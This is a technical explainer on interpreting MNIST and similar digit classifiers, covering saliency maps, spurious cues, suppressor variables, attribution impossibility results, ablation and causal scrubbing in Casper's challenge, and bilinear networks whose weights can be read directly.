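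A network that used only the square would classify about 10% of the test images correctly. This one classified 55% correctly, so it must also have used the strokes, and a faithful map should mark both. Ross and his co-authors compared the gradient with LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image. For a 7 that the network misclassified as a 3, both methods marked the square. LIME was better at showing that the digit itself also mattered, while the gradient sometimes showed where extra lines would change the classification.

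They then trained the network again with an additional penalty on the gradient at the pixels of the square:

penalty = λ × Σ_i ( ∂/∂x_i [log p_0 + … + log p_9] )²

A practical advantage of summing all ten log-probabilities is that the gradient does not fade as the predicted digit's probability approaches 1. When the network assigns a probability close to 1 to a 4, the log-probability of the 4 has almost no gradient, but the gradient of the sum is ten times the difference between the average logit gradient and the gradient of the 4's logit.

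With this penalty, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary MNIST. This suggests that the network no longer relied on the square, and it is better evidence than the maps alone, because a small gradient at the square doesn't guarantee that the network ignores it. The training squares have only ten shades, so a network could be insensitive to small changes around each shade and still respond differently to all ten.

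*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) tested a harder version, in which a coloured patch beside the digit reveals the label, and the patch and digit swap places at random. Penalising the gradient improved on ordinary training, but combining the penalty with training the network to withstand changes to the patch worked far better. How much a cue reduces accuracy also depends on the experiment. In *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), squares in all four corners reduced the accuracy of a different network from 98.7% to 72.5%.

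The penalty requires someone to know where the false cue is. Ross and colleagues also tried a version that does not need this knowledge. They trained a network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, and penalised large gradients at those pixels when training the next network. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the ordinary test accuracy, but some later networks began to use the squares again. The procedure produces networks that rely on different evidence, but a person still has to decide which evidence is legitimate.

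### Coloured MNIST and cues without a position

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced Coloured MNIST in 2019. Its cue is colour, which, unlike a grey square, has no position of its own for a heatmap to mark. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and every digit is red or green. Some labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the group, but in only 10% of the test images. A network that learns the colour therefore does well in training and very badly in testing.

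Suppose a network adds up the red ink, subtracts the green ink and answers "5 to 9" if the result is positive. A red 7 with 100 fully inked pixels scores 100. Each of those pixels contributes 1, so gradient times input gives 1 on the strokes and 0 elsewhere. Integrated gradients from a black baseline gives the same map, and covering a patch with black lowers the score by the amount of ink in the patch. All three maps show a 7, although the network would give the same score to a red scribble with 100 fully inked pixels.

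These maps are all calculated correctly. The strokes supplied the red ink, but one number per position can't distinguish the colour of the ink from its arrangement. Separate maps for the two colours are more informative. This network's gradient is +1 for red and −1 for green at every position, whereas a network that ignored colour would have equal gradients for both. Repainting the 7 in green is an even simpler test, because it changes the colour network's score from 100 to −100 but leaves a shape network's score the same.

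### BlockMNIST and the empty half of the image

Decoy MNIST provides a false cue that a network may or may not use. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, instead added a block that doesn't help predict the label. Each image in their dataset, BlockMNIST, consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a 0 or a 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains the same square of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines for both labels. The digit is in the upper block in half of the images and in the lower block in the rest.

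The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting the whole null block to zero left the answer unchanged for almost every image, which confirmed that its content did not matter. Yet the gradient was large in both blocks in standard networks, with or without filters, while in adversarially trained networks it was large only on the digit. Shah and colleagues found the same difference with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

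"Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?" attributes the marks in the null block, which contains no digit, to feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where other images have their digit. As a control, the paper trained standard networks on images with the digit always in the upper block, and the gradients marked the digit and not the null block. It also proved, for a simplified version of the data, that an ideal network with one very wide hidden layer has equally large gradients in all the places where a signal can occur.

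The effect already appears in a node with two inputs. Let t and u stand for the upper and lower blocks, with +1 for a 1, −1 for a 0 and 0 for no digit. The node t + u classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is (1, 1) wherever the digit is. A node that ignores small inputs behaves differently:

h(t) + h(u), where h(t) = ReLU(t − 0.35) − ReLU(−t − 0.35)

For a 1 in the upper block, t = 1 and u = 0, so the output is 0.65 and the gradient is (1, 0). This node also classifies every image correctly, but a small change to the empty block no longer affects its output. Adversarial training may have a similar effect, although Shah and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

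"Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?" concludes that standard gradients grossly violate the assumption that larger gradients mark pixels more relevant to the prediction. That is right if the gradient is meant to explain what produced this particular answer. But the gradient of t + u correctly reflects the node's sensitivity to the empty block, since putting a digit there would change the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input would remove the empty block's attribution for t + u, because u = 0, but might not do so for the null block in BlockMNIST, which contains ink.

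### False cues that the user does not suspect

Ross and colleagues knew about the grey squares before they looked at the maps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help someone who does not know about a false cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs instead of digits, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

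They first checked that each network really used its cue. They added the cue to images of other classes and counted how often the network switched to the class that the cue indicated. A network counted as relying on the cue if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue. They then compared maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays were:

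| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, images with the tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, images with the tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Images without the tag: similarity between the maps of the two networks | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

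The first row shows that the methods can find a visible cue when the user examines the right images. The second row shows how easily they produce false positives, since the maps also mark the tag for a network that ignores it. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the map of the tag more closely for the normal network (0.76) than for the network that used the tag (0.71). With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

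The third row represents a user who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem. For guided backpropagation, the figure of 0.75 supports this, because the two networks have very similar maps. The other three figures are harder to interpret. They indicate only weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the maps did differ, but we can't judge that difference without knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks would be. A user with only one network could not compare maps anyway.

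In a study of such explanations, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a false cue, participants who saw only predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible false cues. The maps made people more cautious, but the only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept chosen by the user.

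*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown false cues when evaluated with a measure that applies to every type of explanation. Even so, many maps can't reveal a cue that is missing from the image. If a network was trained on Decoy MNIST but is examined only on clean digits, the corners are black, so gradient times input, integrated gradients from black and occlusion with black all assign them zero. The plain gradient can still be large there, as it was in the empty half of the BlockMNIST images. But ordinary fully connected networks often produce speckle in the corners too, so a user who doesn't suspect a false cue may dismiss it as noise.

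### A pixel that helps without carrying information

So far, the planted cue or the digit has carried information about the label. A network may also have a good reason to use a pixel that carries none. Suppose that a scanner darkens some pages evenly. Pixel 1 lies where a stroke may be, so its value is the signal s (the ink) plus the noise n (the darkening). Pixel 2 lies in the margin and contains only the noise:

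x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

If s and n are each either 0 or 0.5, independently and with equal probability, there are four equally likely cases:

| Signal s | Noise n | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 1 − pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A classifier that sees only pixel 1 can identify the signal in at most 75% of cases, because a value of 0.5 is ambiguous. Subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1 gives the right answer every time, so the best rule is f = x₁ − x₂, and its gradient is (1, −1). The saliency map therefore marks both pixels equally strongly, although pixel 2 alone predicts the label no better than guessing. Statisticians call pixel 2 a suppressor variable. For the last row, gradient times input, integrated gradients from black and occlusion with black all give 1 for pixel 1 and −0.5 for pixel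 2.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) bases its tests on this example, which comes from Haufe and colleagues. Gradient-based methods, LIME, SHAP (a widely used method for estimating Shapley values), LRP and deep Taylor decomposition all gave the suppressors some importance. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues then derived mathematically how several popular methods behave on a problem with two inputs and correlated noise. Most of those methods also gave the suppressor some importance.

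Such variables need not be rare. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need the patient's age to interpret a reading. In images, lighting or an object in front of the main subject could play the same role. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much this affects maps in practice.

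Whether the map is wrong depends on what one wants from it. A bright pixel in the margin would mislead someone who wants to know where 4s and 9s differ, but not someone who wants to know what the network uses. If a new scanner always returned 0 for pixel 2, the network would falsely detect a signal in the third row, and a map that left out pixel 2 would not reveal this weakness.

For linear models, a formula from Haufe and colleagues answers the question about the data. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies it to brain recordings, where researchers want to know which regions carry a signal. The formula multiplies the weights by the covariances of the inputs, which measure how the inputs vary together, and divides by the variance of the output. Here that gives

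pattern = ( Cov(x₁, f) / Var(f), Cov(x₂, f) / Var(f) ) = (1, 0)

because f equals the signal and pixel 2 does not vary with it. The weights (1, −1) describe the rule, and the pattern (1, 0) describes where the signal is. DFAX, the method that compares pixel values across labelled images, would also give pixel 2 a score of zero, since its values are equally common with and without the signal. That is correct for the data but leaves out half of the network's rule.

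### Why a complete map may not predict the effect of a change

People often use a heatmap to predict what would happen if a pixel changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large group of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can't guarantee a better prediction than guessing. The group consists of methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness, as before, means that the values add up to the score minus the baseline's score. Linearity means that if the network's score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

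Four functions of a single pixel illustrate the proof. The pixel's value is 0.5, the baseline is 0, and straight lines connect the outputs in the table:

| Function | Output at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Attribution | Effect of slightly more ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Rises |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Falls |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
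| D | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Rises |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0, regardless of the outputs in between. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that more ink raises the score, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the pixel has no effect. Linearity extends the argument to whole images, because a network can depend on one pixel in any of these four ways and ignore the rest.

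The theorem requires a baseline outside the range of changes that the user cares about, and a type of network flexible enough to behave differently near the image and further away. A black baseline usually meets the first condition for an inked pixel, and ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second. Under these conditions, no rule for reading the map can be reliable for every network. If a user who sees an attribution of 0.5 answers "rises" 70% of the time, they will be right 70% of the time for function A and 30% of the time for function B. These two rates add up to 100% whatever rule the user follows, as they would if the user ignored the map.

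The theorem applies only to complete attribution methods, so it is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The plain gradient is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly detects whether the score is sensitive to small enough changes in a pixel. In the table, the gradient is 1, −1, 0 and 1, which matches the last column. The theorem doesn't cover hiding one stroke at a time either, because that method isn't complete, as we saw with the two-stroke node.

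Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in a simple family of curves and in trained networks, which may behave less awkwardly than function B. For curves of the form ax^n − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, a complete and linear attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including MNIST, and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range in either direction. They then tested whether the maps could predict which direction raised the output and which pixels the output was most sensitive to. On MNIST, all the methods, including the gradient and SmoothGrad, performed close to chance.

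The MNIST result should be interpreted with caution. Integrated gradients from a black baseline gives every black pixel a value of zero, so it can't predict the direction for about four pixels in five. The gradient can be nonzero at black pixels, so this doesn't explain its poor result. Changes of 10% may be too large for it, since the theorem guarantees success only for much smaller ones.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that giving each input its own score can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two strokes always occur together, and two equally accurate networks each use a different one. Faithful rankings must put a different stroke first for each network,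 but stability requires the same ranking for both. Faithfulness is the property to keep when explaining a single network.

### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on enough altered images to answer it. Suppose the question is whether raising a pixel by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the output never changes by more than L per unit of ink. They show that a test with n random values of the pixel raises no false alarms and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

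1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs grows steeply when pixels can act together. For ten pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of real effects.

Testing for a cue takes much less computation when one knows what kind of cue to look for. For Decoy MNIST, one can give the corner square each of its ten shades in turn and see whether the predicted digit changes, which takes ten runs per image. But someone has to suspect the square first. A heatmap of an image that contains the square can raise that suspicion, and the ten runs can then confirm or refute it.

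## From output nodes to hidden units

Trying ten different shades for the corner square of a Decoy MNIST image shows whether the network uses the square, but not how. The effect may pass through a few hidden units that respond only to the square, or through units that also respond to strokes. Saliency maps, occlusion and activation maximisation relate an output node to pixels, so they don't show which hidden units carry the evidence or how the network combines it.

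For the last layer of hidden units, some arithmetic supplies part of the answer. Each logit is a weighted sum of those units plus a bias, so

z_4 − z_9 = Σ_j h_j (w_j4 − w_j9) + (b_4 − b_9)

where h_j is the activity of hidden unit j, w_j4 and w_j9 are its weights to the two output nodes, and b_4 and b_9 are the biases. Suppose that three units have activities of 2, 5 and 0, and that their weights to the 4 exceed their weights to the 9 by 1.5, −0.2 and 3. They contribute 3, −1 and 0 to the difference. The most active unit counts slightly against a 4, and the unit with the largest weight contributes nothing for this image. Melander, Alaoui and Baccus (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, break hidden units' contributions down into recurring patterns, and report that these reveal causal processes that the activities alone do not.

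The effect of a unit in an earlier layer passes through further ReLUs, so one can't read it off a single set of weights. Ablation measures it by replacing the unit's activity with another value and running the rest of the network. The nodes f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) and g(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) from the first section give the same output for any strokes, but setting their hidden units to zero separates them:

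| Strokes (a, b) | f and g intact | f without its hidden unit | g without its first unit | g without its second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The hidden unit in f keeps the output low until ink appears. In g, the first unit raises the output and the second stops it from exceeding 1. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls such interventions causal testing and distinguishes them from methods that only observe activity.

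### A network trained on a secret rule

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made up a rule that sorts MNIST images into two classes, 0 and 1. He trained a small network of filters on the resulting labels, and it labelled 95.58% of test images correctly. He then published the network without the rule and challenged others to recover the rule by working out how the network operates. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper explains that he wanted a problem the solvers had not chosen, because too much research on the insides of networks uses models and tasks picked to suit the methods.

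Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved Casper's challenge. They had the MNIST images and a few hints, including an image of a 1, but not Casper's labels. The network has a layer of 200 hidden units just before its two output nodes. To follow the logit difference, they subtracted one output node's 200 weights from the other's, which gave the direction in the hidden layer that matters for the answer.

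They then plotted the hidden layer's activity for many images, using principal component analysis to reduce the 200 numbers per image to two. This method finds the directions along which the activities vary most, and the first two accounted for roughly 90% of the variation. The images lay along two lines that formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms. Class 1 therefore seemed to contain two different kinds of image, and class 0 everything else. The output weights were consistent with this, since every important hidden unit pushed the answer towards class 1.

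Heimersheim and Hobbhahn next used activation maximisation to find out what the two arms represented. Prototypes of the logit difference and of the arms were unclear. When an output can reach a high value in two ways, its prototype can easily mix them, as with digits that have more than one form. The prototypes of the 200 single units were more helpful. Many showed either a striped "1" or its inverse, with a dark stroke and bright surroundings. The units with these prototypes were the ones that made up the arms.

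The hint image turned out to lie further along one arm than any other image in the data. The furthest image on the other arm was a 0, which did not suggest anything to them at first. They then inverted the hint image, turning black into white and white into black, and the result lay exactly in the direction of the second arm. After some trial and error they settled on the score

s(x) = Σ_i x_i (c_i − 0.5)

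where x_i is a pixel of the image and c_i is the same pixel of the hint image, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring grey edges, ink on the stroke of the hint image counts +½ and ink anywhere else counts −½. An image belongs to class 1 if its score is very high or very low, and to class 0 if it lies in between. A bold 0 has a great deal of ink around the place where the 1 would be, which explains why a 0 was at the end of the second arm. With the thresholds that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn chose, about 17,000 images count as like the 1, about 14,000 as unlike it and about 29,000 as neither.

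This rule gives the same label as the network for 96.2% of images. The network mislabels more than 4% of test images, so no simple rule was expected to match it much better.

Casper confirmed the solution, although he had defined his rule differently. He used the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the pixels of the image and those of the hint image:

d(x) = Σ_i |x_i − c_i|

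Small and large distances mean class 1, and medium distances mean class 0. If every pixel of the hint image is either 0 or 1, then d(x) = Σ_i c_i − 2s(x), because a pixel with c_i = 1 contributes 1 − x_i to both sides and a pixel with c_i = 0 contributes x_i. Since Σ_i c_i is constant, the two rules sort the images identically, apart from small differences due to the grey edges of the hint image.

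### Replacing the activity of the detectors

A rule that predicts 96.2% of the labels only describes how inputs relate to outputs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also proposed a mechanism, in which 48 of the 200 units detect the "1", 31 detect its inverse and the other 121 are idle. They tested this by intervening on the units.

The first ablations set detectors to zero, on the assumption that a detector outputs zero when it has nothing to detect. But zeroing the inverse-1 detectors moved almost all images into class 1. The resting level of these detectors was below zero, which kept ordinary images in class 0. Some invented numbers show the problem. The "1" detectors together contribute 0 to the logit difference at rest and 3 when they respond. The inverse-1 detectors contribute −2 at rest and 1 when they respond, and a constant adds 0.5. The network outputs class 1 if the total is positive.

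| Image | Intact | Inverse-1 detectors at zero | Inverse-1 detectors at their minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| In between | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Unlike the 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Setting the detectors to zero pushes every total above zero, whereas setting them to their minimum changes the totals only for the images they are supposed to detect. Choosing this value is like choosing the fill in occlusion, because hidden units also have no universal value for "nothing there".

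Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore replaced each unit's activity with its lowest value in the dataset. They split the images into two halves, those more like the 1 and those more like its inverse. On the images more like the inverse, removing the inverse-1 detectors reduced performance to 50%, while removing the "1" detectors had almost no effect. On the images more like the 1, the results were reversed. The 50% probably does not reflect random guessing. If the network assigns every image in one half to class 0, it will be right about 50% of the time, because about half of those images belong to class 0.

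Ablation is also a common test for large language models. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for example, sets selected units to zero at nearly every position in a text and leaves the rest unchanged, to test whether those units have a causal effect. The digit network shows why researchers should check a unit's resting level in such experiments.

The last test, known as causal scrubbing, replaces activities with values borrowed from other images. If the explanation is right, swapping activities between images that it treats as equivalent should not change the answer:

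1. Give each idle unit its activity for a random image.
2. If a detector should be at rest, give it its activity for another random image for which it should also be at rest.
3. If a detector should be responding, give it its activity for an image with nearly the same score s(x).

Making all these replacements at once left between 93% and 94% of the network's labels unchanged. The figure fell below 93% only when the scores of the swapped images could differ by more than 1%. Because the two classes are nearly equal in size, an explanation with no merit would preserve only about half of the labels.

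About 6% of the network's behaviour therefore remained unexplained. The explanation also begins at the layer of 200 units. It covers what these units respond to and how the output nodes combine their activations, but not how the earlier filters calculate the resemblance to a 1, so the understanding of the detectors themselves is still functional.

Casper calls the result a clear win for studying mechanisms and considers the causal scrubbing its most compelling evidence. He regrets supplying the hint image, because it allowed one person to find the rule by playing with the network, without examining its internals. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint, but nobody can test that now. The interventions are less dependent on the hint, because they test the claimed mechanism regardless of how someone came up with it.

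Casper's second challenge was a small transformer that sorts pairs of numbers into two classes by a more complicated rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it worked but did not recover the rule. They argued that recovering it was not feasible because the network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby ones. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He takes it as evidence against the idea that networks generally contain a neat program, and expects little progress from attempts to explain large networks thoroughly.

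Casper describes both challenges as toys. The follow-up competition used a photograph classifier with planted triggers, and entrants had to produce pictures that would help people recognise the triggers. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, it ended in March 2024 with four successful entries, one of which set a record.

### Single units or directions

In Casper's network, the prototypes of single units were easier to read than those of directions that combine many units. There is no general reason to expect this. Suppose one hidden unit has the activity a + b and another a − b, where a and b are the amounts of ink in two strokes and a is larger. Neither unit represents a single stroke, but half the sum of their activities is exactly a. Someone who examined the units one at a time would miss this, even though it is easy to compute.

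In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used MNIST to test whether single hidden units are more meaningful than random combinations of units. They first found the test images that most activated a single hidden unit in a convolutional network. The top images for one unit were mostly 5s, 0s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom. They then multiplied the activities of all the units in the layer by random numbers, added the results, and found the images with the highest totals. These images had just as much in common. For one set of random numbers, they were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activities and not in individual units.

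The evidence is short rows of images, which the researchers described after seeing them. Similar digits produce similar activities, so the top images for almost any direction will resemble one another. The experiment therefore shows that similar top images are poor evidence that a unit has a particular role, but it is less convincing as proof that units have no such roles.

Later studies of photograph classifiers have found evidence in favour of interpreting single units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites the finding that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found units that respond to trees in networks that were never given trees as a label. But many units respond to several apparently unrelated things, which *Interpreting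 Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives as a main reason for preferring directions. It adds that directions have problems too, because the ReLUs mean that strengthening a pattern of activity can change its direction in the next layer as well as its strength.

### Predictions that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos argue that pictures of single units encourage three assumptions that researchers seldom check: that the picture represents what the unit does, that the unit has a clearly defined function, and that the unit is typical of the network. Their example for the first is a unit that responds to static. A search for its preferred image may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

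They show how to make claims about units refutable by working through a series of increasingly strong hypotheses. Adapted to units that detect curves in digits, it runs as follows:

| Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Curve detectors are the foundation of the network | Too vague for any result to refute |
| If curves matter, the network should contain curve detectors | Testable, but such units could exist without affecting the answer |
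| If the network needs curve detectors, removing them should lower its accuracy | Tests a cause, but doesn't predict which digits will suffer |
| Removing a detector should lower accuracy on curved digits in proportion to how selective it is. If directions matter more, removing a curve direction should do more damage | Makes specific predictions and compares two explanations |

The tests on Casper's network come close to the last row. The explanation predicted which group of units would matter for which half of the images, and where each group would have no effect. If removing the "1" detectors had hurt performance equally on both halves, the explanation would have failed, even though the rule still predicted 96.2% of the labels.

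Leavitt and Morcos also warn against reading too much into ablation. Several studies removed single units and found that those responding mainly to one class were no more important than the rest. Redundancy may hide a unit's role, just as hiding one stroke changes nothing if another is enough to identify the digit. This is a good reason to remove whole groups of units, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did. Even a large effect shows only that the trained network depends on the unit, not that it had to develop one like it. In an earlier study, Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selective units by penalising them during training. The resulting networks largely did not need them, and some became more accurate.

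### Networks with readable weights

Reverse-engineering an ordinary network takes a lot of work, so some researchers change the network instead, for example by removing most of its weights to make it sparse. They can often remove well over 95% of the weights without losing much accuracy. A person can then follow the remaining connections in a diagram, with the first layer drawn as small pictures.

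In one sparse MNIST network, the logit for 2 was −2.39 for every image, so its saliency map would be blank, as with the artificially shifted logit described earlier. The network classified an image as a 2 whenever the other nine logits were all below −2.39. In the same network, ink in the top few rows was strong evidence against a 7. This may be because MNIST images are centred, which places a top-heavy 7 lower in the frame. A diagram of a sparse network shows everything the network computes, but for larger networks it soon becomes too complicated to follow.

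Another option is to replace the ReLU with an operation that is easier to analyse. A hidden unit in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained digit classifiers with one such layer. Each logit is then a sum of products of pairs of pixels, which linear algebra can rewrite exactly as

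z(x) = λ_1 (v_1 · x)² + λ_2 (v_2 · x)² + …

Each v, called an eigenvector, is a pattern of positive and negative values that one can display as a picture. Its eigenvalue λ gives the strength and sign of its effect. For a node that returns ab, which fires fully only if both strokes are present, the result is

ab = ½ ((a + b)/√2)² − ½ ((a − b)/√2)²

The first pattern responds to ink in either stroke, and the second subtracts from the output when the strokes differ. If only one stroke is present, both terms equal ¼ and cancel, but if both are present, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The formula shows how the node combines the two strokes, which a heatmap with 0.5 on each stroke does not.

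In the MNIST networks, only a few patterns for each digit had a substantial effect, and removing all but a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For a 5, the two strongest positive patterns detect the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. The strongest negative pattern for a 4 detects ink that would probably turn it into a 9. When Pearce and colleagues trained the same network several times, the strongest patterns from different runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

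The patterns also helped explain individual answers. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well, and the network classified it as a 5 because the negative patterns lowered the score for 5 the least. A heatmap of the logit for 5 alone could not have shown this.

Whether such patterns are interpretable is still judged by eye, but Pearce and colleagues also used them to make a prediction. In networks trained without added noise, some patterns had strong values at the outer edge of the image, where fewer than 1% of digits have ink. They used these values to build a mask for the edge pixels, without running the network. Adding the mask to ordinary digits caused more errors than adding randomly rearranged masks, and steered the answers towards the intended digit. This is good evidence that the network was sensitive to those pixels.

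They also trained a bilinear network on Casper's task. Its weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding pattern was the target 1. Squaring the match with this pattern gives a high value both for images that resemble the 1 and for images that resemble its inverse, so a single term captures most of the rule. Pearce and colleagues needed neither the hint nor the data for this. But the method does not work on Casper's original network, and a layer that computes squares is unusually well suited to a rule of the form "very like or very unlike". (They describe the rule in terms of cosine similarity instead of L1 distance, so the two tasks may not have been identical.)

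The squares also make the patterns harder to read. A pattern responds to ink in either its positive or its negative regions, but ink in one cancels ink in the other. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, found signs that the positive and negative regions can hold different orientations of the same digit. It also suggests converting existing networks to bilinear ones by training them further. As with robust training, the explanation would then describe the converted network, not necessarily the original.

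Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, extended the approach to several layers and to photographs of house numbers. Their three-layer network classified 85.4% of the digits correctly, compared with 87.3% for a similar ReLU network. They could discard about 70% of their network's internal dimensions without losing accuracy. The first two layers after the input did little more than add up patterns, so they could trace digit-like shapes from the last layer back to the pixels. They caution that deeper networks may combine their layers in more complicated ways.

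### Finding changes that ordinary test images miss

Readable weights can also reveal behaviour that no ordinary image triggers. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare bilinear networks directly through their weights. They trained a classifier on house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to the upper right corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. Comparing the network's outputs on clean images before and after the further training missed this backdoor, but comparing the weights detected it and traced it to the output node for 9. The weight comparison requires an earlier, clean version of the network, which someone who receives a finished classifier may not have.

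For ordinary networks, interventions remain the main test, and their result depends on which explanations the researcher considers. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images of three coloured digits in which each digit's colour indicates its size. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit, the answers disagreed with the digits' shapes 26% of the time, as often as they would if colour alone determined them.

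Their method starts with a list of possible explanations and repeatedly chooses an edit for which the remaining explanations predict different answers. It discards those that the network's answer contradicts, and stops when no permitted edit could separate the rest. This took 13.6 edits per image on average. If the correct explanation is on the list, the remaining explanations are guaranteed to predict the effect of every permitted edit correctly. But if the network bypasses an internal unit that every listed explanation relies on, this guarantee can fail without warning for interventions on that unit. In such cases, twenty additional random interventions refuted 69% of the guarantees.
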